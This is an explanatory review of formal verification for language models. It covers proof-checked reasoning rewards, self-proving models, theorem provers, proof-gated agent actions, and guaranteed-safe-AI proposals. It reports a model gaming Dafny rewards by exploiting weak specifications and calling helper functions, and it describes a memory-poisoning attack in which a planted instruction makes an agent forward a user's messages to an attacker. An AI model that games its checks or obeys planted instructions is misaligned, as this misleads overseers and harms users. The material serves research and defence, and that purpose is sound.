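Cao and colleagues say that their approach penalizes errors in intermediate steps, but the reward has no term for the results of the formal checks. The checks only give the model information while it reasons. A response can contain a disproved step and still earn nearly 4 points if its final answer is right. Another language model judges whether the answer is right, because fixed rules couldn't grade such varied problems.

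Rewarding a model only for its final answer isn't enough to ensure valid reasoning. When Cao and colleagues checked ordinary chains of thought, they formally disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong answers. Some of those steps may have been sound but mistranslated into logic, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge can happen with ambiguous or commonsense-heavy text. But the rates are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found about 35% of steps unsupported on FOLIO, which supplies formal premises.

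### Where the improvement came from

Cao and colleagues report that their models beat the best earlier ones by an average of 10.4% with 7 billion parameters and 14.2% with 14 billion. These are relative gains in the average score on six benchmarks, which rose from 47.0 to 51.9 for the smaller model and from 51.3 to 58.6 for the larger one, or by 4.9 and 7.3 points. The smaller model's closest competitor was SimpleTIR, which scored 49.4, not the model that scored 47.0. The table shows how versions of Qwen2.5 7B scored on benchmarks including KOR-Bench, which tests logic, and AIME 2024.

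| Model | KOR-Bench | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 9.4 | 43.7 |
| RLPR | 42.2 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| SimpleTIR, which runs Python code | 37.0 | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| Cao and colleagues, without formal checks | 35.7 | 4.8 | 37.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, with formal checks | 51.0 | 20.8 | 51.9 |

The last two rows used the same training data, but the 15-point gap between them may overstate the value of logical checks. The version without checks was a weak baseline, scoring 54.4 on MATH-500 when the base model scored 60.2 before any training. The checks also let the model calculate with software, and SimpleTIR's result on AIME suggests that this alone can help a great deal. The lead on KOR-Bench is better evidence for logical checks, because SimpleTIR could also run code and did much worse there.

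Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised the 7B model's average from 30.0 to 49.8. Reinforcement learning added 2.1 points.

Too much checking made the model worse at mathematics. In an early version, every step had to end in a verdict of "proved" or "disproved", and the model would use Z3 to confirm a sum instead of adding the numbers. In one problem, it had to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model wrote a confused check, received the verdict "disproved", explained it away and answered 81, which isn't a cube. Cao and colleagues then let the model calculate directly and choose when to use a formal check.

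### Models that prove each answer

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't tell a user whether a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to convince a verifier of each answer separately. The verifier is a fast program written by people for one task. It receives the question and the answer, may put further questions to the model, some of them chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects. It must satisfy two conditions:

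- *Completeness*: some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- *Soundness*: for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with a probability greater than s, a small number called the soundness error.

The soundness condition covers provers with unlimited computing power that know exactly how the verifier works, so it also covers a model that training has made very good at getting past the verifier.

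A model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β, averaged over typical questions. Such a model is right with probability at least β − s, because the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s. This bound on wrong answers holds for every question, including any the model fails on. If the verifier rejects an answer, the user can ask again or try another model.

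The greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers, is a good example. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21 is 3. As proof, it can supply the numbers −2 and 3, since

−2 × 30 + 3 × 21 = 3

The verifier checks this equation and that 3 divides both 30 and 21. Any number that divides 30 and 21 also divides the left side, so it divides 3 and can't be larger than 3. These checks never accept a wrong answer, so s is zero.

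Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of interactions in which the verifier accepted an honest prover's proof, so this method needs a supply of proofs. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The model must therefore already succeed some of the time. Their proof that transcript learning converges relies on assumptions such as convexity, which neural networks generally don't satisfy.

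*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports tests of its methods on computing greatest common divisors. A model trained with a version of transcript learning that uses annotated transcripts gave an answer and convinced the verifier of it in 96% of cases. This shows that a model can learn to do both, but on a task that a short conventional program solves perfectly.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a widespread way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. But in many such systems, the "verifier" only compares the final answer with a known one. That works in training, but it gives the user no certificate for a new question. Other researchers have replaced the handwritten verifier with a trained one, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) and the prover-verifier games described earlier. This allows training on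 tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but it gives up the guarantee for every question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research in this area assumes the checker makes no mistakes, which is a strong assumption if the checker is a person.

### Formal provers in late 2026

Competition mathematics is now largely too easy to test the best provers. Tan reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the IMO in 2024, Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold in 2025, and Seed-Prover 1.5 later solved nearly 88% of PutnamBench. Lwin's framework has since solved all of PutnamBench. Research mathematics is now the harder test, including problems like those in OpenAI's recent manuscripts.

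Provers for software have also improved quickly. In March 2026, Goedel-Code-Prover, with only 8 billion parameters, proved 62.0% of 427 theorems about programs. The strongest other model in Li and colleagues' comparison proved about 24%, but the models did not all have the same amount of computation. Goedel-Code-Prover proved 68.8% on VERINA, where o3 had completed proofs for 4.9% of the tasks. Claude Code's strict score of 89 out of 100 on VeriSoftBench is more recent but comes from a different set of tasks.

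### Meeting the specification but missing the point

A model trained with a proof checker may learn to satisfy the checker without doing what the developer wanted. Tan documents this in an experiment in which Qwen2.5 7B had to write Dafny programs that met formal specifications. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

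Tan then looked at the model's programs for five of these tasks and found two kinds of shortcut. Some specifications were too weak. One described a packing problem in English, but its formal part required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Other specifications included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny correctly accepted these programs because they met the specifications. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from shortcuts, but they show that the reward was a poor measure of programming skill.

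The reward software already rejected programs that altered the specification or switched off verification, so Tan changed the training tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the English description and for how much of the solution it revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of them. In a new training run on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. After filtering, a reward was more likely to reflect a real solution, but rewards were also much rarer, and GRPO learns little from a group in which every attempt fails.

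Tan let the model try each task up to four times and showed it Dafny's error messages after each failure. Success on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), so earlier successes earned more. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from verifying 5.4% of tasks within four attempts to verifying 31.1%. Tan also compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% from the previous run, but that run used a smaller model, allowed one attempt and measured average reward.

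The model seems to have learned how to write better first attempts but not how to repair failed ones. Of 256 successes in the training logs, 242 came on the first attempt. After a failed first attempt, the model often submitted almost empty changes instead of attempting a repair.

The safeguards described earlier, such as a second kernel, an axiom audit and AIProver's reward for proving the right theorem, protect other parts of the process. Before training, developers could also run a few trivial programs, such as one that always returns 0, against every specification and remove any task that one of them passes.

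The metric also has to be able to detect the problem. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that change the specification or use a forbidden command. The program that returned 0 did neither, so it would count as a success. To catch it, somebody has to compare the program with the English description or run it on hidden tests whose correct answers are known.

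## Proofs as a condition for an agent's actions and claims

An *agent*, a language model that can use tools such as a file system or a mailbox, needs a check before it acts. A reader can ignore a wrong answer, but sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup can't be undone. In the usual design, the model has no direct access to the tools. It proposes an action in a fixed format, and a separate program, the *gate*, allows or blocks it.

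### Conditions before and after an action

The gate's rules come in pairs, following a method that the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A *precondition* must be true before the action starts, and a *postcondition* must be true after it ends. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a paper from the company Ascendr, uses such a pair to define a certificate for an action. The certificate is a Lean record of the action and the states before and after it. It also contains proofs that the precondition held, that the action leads from the first state to the second, and that the postcondition holds.

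Suppose an agent has to clear old files from the folder `/work/tmp`. The computer's owner could set these preconditions for deleting a file, which are of the kinds that Koomullil tested:

- The file is in `/work/tmp`.
- Nobody has changed it for at least 30 days.
- It belongs to the user who started the task.
- The agent has deleted fewer than five files so far.

The postcondition is that the file no longer exists, every other file is unchanged and the count of deletions has risen by one. If the model proposes deleting `march.log`, the process has three steps:

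1. The gate looks up the file's location, age and owner, and the number of earlier deletions. The file is 45 days old, it belongs to the right user and the agent has deleted two others, so the precondition is true.
2. A fixed program deletes the file.
3. The gate looks at the folder again and tests the postcondition.

Each condition is a comparison that a program can evaluate, so the model doesn't have to search for a proof, unlike a programmer who wrote a packet filter in proof-carrying code. Most of the work is therefore in choosing the conditions.

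Suppose the owner forgets to include the age condition, and the model proposes deleting `thesis.docx`, which the user saved in that folder this morning. The other three conditions are true, so the program deletes the thesis. The postcondition is also true, because the thesis is gone, the other files are unchanged and the count has risen by one. Lean accepts the certificate, which contains no error.

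If only the rule for deleting files has an age condition, the agent could still overwrite the thesis by moving another file to the same name, so each tool needs its own conditions. A postcondition can show that the program did too much, such as deleting a whole folder, but only after the damage is done.

### Why a sound gate let a third of the unsafe actions through

Koomullil tested the method with GPT-5 in an isolated file system, on five tasks such as cleaning up and reorganizing files. After two ordinary steps, the test software inserted unsafe proposals as if the agent had made them. Of the 18 proposals, all written by hand, some referred to files outside the permitted area, such as a private login key, and some would have deleted recent files or other people's files. One task had a series of six deletions where the limit was five.

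The Lean-checked gate blocked 12 of the 18 proposals, or 67%. A deny-list, which rejects commands that match forbidden text patterns, blocked 5, or 28%. Neither blocked any of six legitimate but destructive actions. Koomullil had set a target of 95% before the test and reports that the gate missed it. With so few proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the gate's block rate is wide, from 44% to 89%.

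Five of the six misses were the first five deletions in the series, which the limit allowed. The sixth action moved a recent file, in a task whose rule for moving files had no age condition. The gate blocked every action that broke a written condition, so it was sound, and the 67% measures how well the conditions matched the list of unsafe actions. With a limit of three deletions, the same checker would have blocked 14 of the 18, or 78%, but it would also have blocked any legitimate clean-up of more than three files.

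The test shows that conditions on the state of the files work better than text patterns, which can't take a file's age into account. An ordinary program that checked the same conditions would presumably have blocked the same 12 proposals, so the test doesn't show what Lean added. Lean's contribution is a theorem that if every step in a run has a valid certificate, then every step met its stated conditions.

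The results also don't show how often an agent would propose such actions. Koomullil had planned to use malicious instructions, but in a preliminary check GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them.

Actions that are each permitted can cause harm together, as the five deletions might. Koomullil suggests rules about the order of actions, such as requiring a login before a money transfer, and has specified them but not yet implemented them in Lean.

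### Checking a plan before the agent starts

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use preconditions and postconditions to check *workflows*, written plans that divide a task into steps for a language model. Another language model reads the instructions for each step and writes its conditions. A Lean library then checks the workflow in three layers:

- *Structure*: the agent can reach every step, and each step reads only variables that already have a value.
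- *Meaning*: the results of earlier steps guarantee the precondition of each later one.
- *Execution*: after a run, software tests the postconditions to find the step that failed.

In one software-repair workflow, the `verify_fix` step needed evidence from the step that made the repair. Each step runs without access to the earlier conversation, so `verify_fix` would not have had that evidence. The semantic check detected this problem before anyone ran the workflow.

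Lean proves that the plan is consistent, assuming that whenever a step's precondition is true, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postcondition. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*. A workflow that passes the check can still fail, because a model that can repair a bug may not do so.

The third layer looks for such failures, but only some of its tests are formal. Lean checks conditions that have exact definitions, Python programs test others, and a language model judges those stated only in English. In one run, the software traced the failure to a step that had treated a repair as verified while tests were still failing.

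To test whether the check of meaning is useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed it, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software repairs, the models solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI papers, they answered 36.6% correctly with the passing workflows and 27.5% with the failing ones.

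With only three workflows per group, one bad plan could account for much of the gap. The passing workflows for software also tended to have better loops for retrying failed steps, so the check may partly be selecting plans that were better in other ways. The conditions themselves seem reliable, since a manual review found errors in 36 of 1,460 (2.5%) and correcting them changed no verdict.

Wang and colleagues also had a model revise workflows after failures, which raised the share of solved repairs from 56.9% to 64.4%. Part of this gain must come from having another attempt with the test results available. A fairer comparison gave both guided and unguided revision a second attempt at 20 questions about papers that the agents had first answered incorrectly. Revisions guided by the formal check solved about 7 percentage points more than unguided revisions, a difference of only one or two questions.

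### Claims that need a tool call behind them

An agent also reports what it has found, and a false report can do as much damage as a wrong action. Koomullil describes a medical tool that rates a recommendation as 95% supported even though one of the recommendation's claims, about a patient's kidney function, contradicts the drug label the tool retrieved. A second kind of certificate adds up the evidence against each claim and withholds an answer if too much of it is contradicted. In a test on questions about encyclopedia articles, this check caught every planted contradiction but wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. Its proof assumes that a model has correctly judged which passages contradict which claims.

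Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, goes further and requires a recorded tool call behind every claim marked "verified". The system, EG-VAR, answers questions about tables. If the question is which US state has the highest rate of HIV infection, it works like this:

1. A language model translates the question into a Lean goal, which asks for a state and evidence that its rate is the highest.
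2. The model calls a tool that finds the row with the largest value. The *runtime*, the program that runs the tools, adds the result to the Lean file as an axiom.
3. A *lift*, a rule written in advance for this table, converts the statement about cells into one about the world: Alabama has the highest rate.
4. The model proposes a proof. If Lean accepts it, the system publishes the answer as verified. If no proposed proof passes, the system abstains.

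Only the runtime can add tool results, so the model can't invent one. Ren proves that every tool result behind a verified claim comes from a recorded call and that Lean has checked every inference. The proof assumes that Lean, the runtime, the basic definitions and the lifts are correct. If they are, a "verified" answer follows from the table, but it may still be wrong if the question was mistranslated or the data is false.

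Ren changed some of the values in the tables to test whether models follow a table that contradicts what they learned in training. In one table, Mont Blanc was 4,500 metres high, lower than Monte Rosa at 4,634. On 20 questions with small changes like this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the table 10 times without tools, 18 times with tools and 20 times with EG-VAR. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it every time with tools alone, so the proofs made no difference for that model.

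EG-VAR answered all 120 questions about unaltered tables correctly, while Sonnet with the same tools answered 114 (95%) correctly. But EG-VAR received finished Lean goals for this test, which ruled out translation errors. When Sonnet had to write the goals, EG-VAR answered 84.2% correctly, a smaller share than Sonnet with tools alone. Ren attributes 3.3% of the outcomes to translation errors. The remaining questions without a correct answer were due to abstentions, unfinished attempts, ambiguous questions and benchmark errors. With the stronger Claude Opus, 87.5% of the outcomes were correct answers and 1.7% were translation errors. Requiring proofs thus reduced coverage in realistic use. All the tests also involved single tables, for which lifts are comparatively easy to write.

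### Approving what an agent remembers

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant instructions in these notes that take effect later. In the benchmark Trojan Hippo, a malicious email puts an instruction into the agent's memory. Several sessions later, the user asks about a sensitive topic such as taxes, and the instruction causes the agent to send the user's message to the attacker.

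*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted text away from the model that uses the tools. That model sees only a *handle*, a label that stands for the hidden text. A second model, which has no tools, searches the memory. Before any hidden text reaches the first model or a sensitive tool, a gate shows the exact text with its source and the user's instruction, and a person or a language model approves or rejects it.

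Jiang and colleagues prove two properties, and Lean has checked the core of both proofs for a single user:

- *Action integrity*: everything passed to a sensitive tool is either text that the user typed or text that the gate approved, character for character, for that tool.
- *Reasoning integrity*: hidden text can influence the model only through what the gate displays and decides.

The second property compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same user input and random choices but different hidden text. With DT for the full record of displays and decisions, and Beh for the model's behaviour, it states that

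if DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂), then Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Both proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored text and displays it faithfully. They also treat anything the gate approves as trusted, so the guarantee does not cover bad approvals. An approval applies to one text and one tool, but not to the purpose or the rest of the call. If a user approves an address for one email, the agent can later combine it with text approved for a different email.

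In tests with four models, Jiang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks when a language model decided which requests to approve. But at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when the gate approved everything, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models judge requests. Jiang and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt their text to the model at the gate. The automated gates rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests. In the worst case, a combined score for useful abilities fell to 50, compared with about 90 with ideal decisions.

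One of the competing defences shows why a proof about a policy may not apply to the software meant to enforce it. Its policy blocked outgoing email once the agent had read untrusted content, yet two of 20 attacks succeeded against the model GLM-5 in each of two configurations. The attacks succeeded because the code didn't follow the policy. Jiang and colleagues found that the email search updated one record of whether the session was trusted, while the sending tool checked another.

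PerMIT can also share approvals. Once ten users or agents have approved a text for a tool, others can use it without a new approval. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a malicious text has at most a 0.9% chance per attempt of becoming shared, if the attacker controls no more than two identities and each honest reviewer has at least a 60% chance of detecting the text. The risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the live test, none of 12 malicious texts became shared, but each community used a single model family to write and review its entries, which makes reviewers more likely to make the same mistakes.

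### The argument for guaranteed safety

These systems protect files, tables and notes. Some researchers want to apply the same principle to AI systems powerful enough to endanger humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from these premises:

- No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem in a sound system.
- Checking a proof is cheap. One checker for standard mathematics has only 300 lines of code.
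- An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to harmful actions.
- Engineers can build hardware that acts only after it has checked a proof of safety.

They conclude that people could control an AI without understanding or trusting it. Their example is a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesizer and drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past every check.

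Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the *only* path to guaranteed control. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This works for a finite computer with a complete description. If the description of a physical system is incomplete, however, the violation may exist only in a situation that the description allows but that never occurs. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want a proof, but a system that hasn't been proved safe doesn't necessarily have an exploitable flaw.

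Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader version. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A system in this family has three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
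- a *verifier*, which establishes that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and other drivers, and the specification would include traffic rules. Software in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a backup system if they didn't.

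### Objections and replies

People disagree about what counts as harm, and a developer who substitutes a measurable proxy runs into *Goodhart's law*, by which a measure stops being reliable once a system optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reply that narrow specifications are often enough, that AI could help to write and criticize broader ones, and that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal. The last reply shows that the problem is shared but doesn't solve it. A verifier also can't reject a harmful plan that no written rule forbids, as a human reviewer could.

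The world may also be too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe for n steps if the model is right. The AI is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is equally valid. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, which a proof checker can't do.

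Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated plan against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, whereas an attacker needs only one plan that works. The AI's predictions might also come from a neural network that nobody can inspect. They concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for clarity, and suggest specifying a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. This avoids predicting what people will do, but a wide range could make almost any useful action impossible to certify.

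Such proofs may not be achievable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates both proposals, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real general AI safe. He suspects that a design simple enough for such a proof would need an infeasible amount of computation, and notes that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. On physics, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions.

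On feasibility, they reply that a verifier can check an AI's output without analysing the network that produced it, as Koomullil's gate does. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and convert what networks have learned into conventional code that is easier to verify. Either approach reduces what must be proved about the network, but a proof about an action's effects still needs a world model.

### Uneven progress by late 2026

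Proof search has advanced the most. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the two hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. Since then, provers such as Goedel-Code-Prover have improved quickly on theorems about programs. They are still far from proving any given software correct, but their progress supports the 2023 expectation that AI would make proofs much easier to produce.

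The agent systems show less progress on specifications and world models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in any context. Koomullil's file conditions fit level 3, which consists of handwritten rules for limited properties. None of the four agent systems has a model of how an action affects people. EG-VAR needs a separate set of audited lifts for each table, and PerMIT leaves the consequences of an approved action to whoever approves it.

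Both groups recommend starting with tasks that have short specifications, such as building a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine would be valuable, but if its specification were a list of known pathogens, it could still make a dangerous new one.
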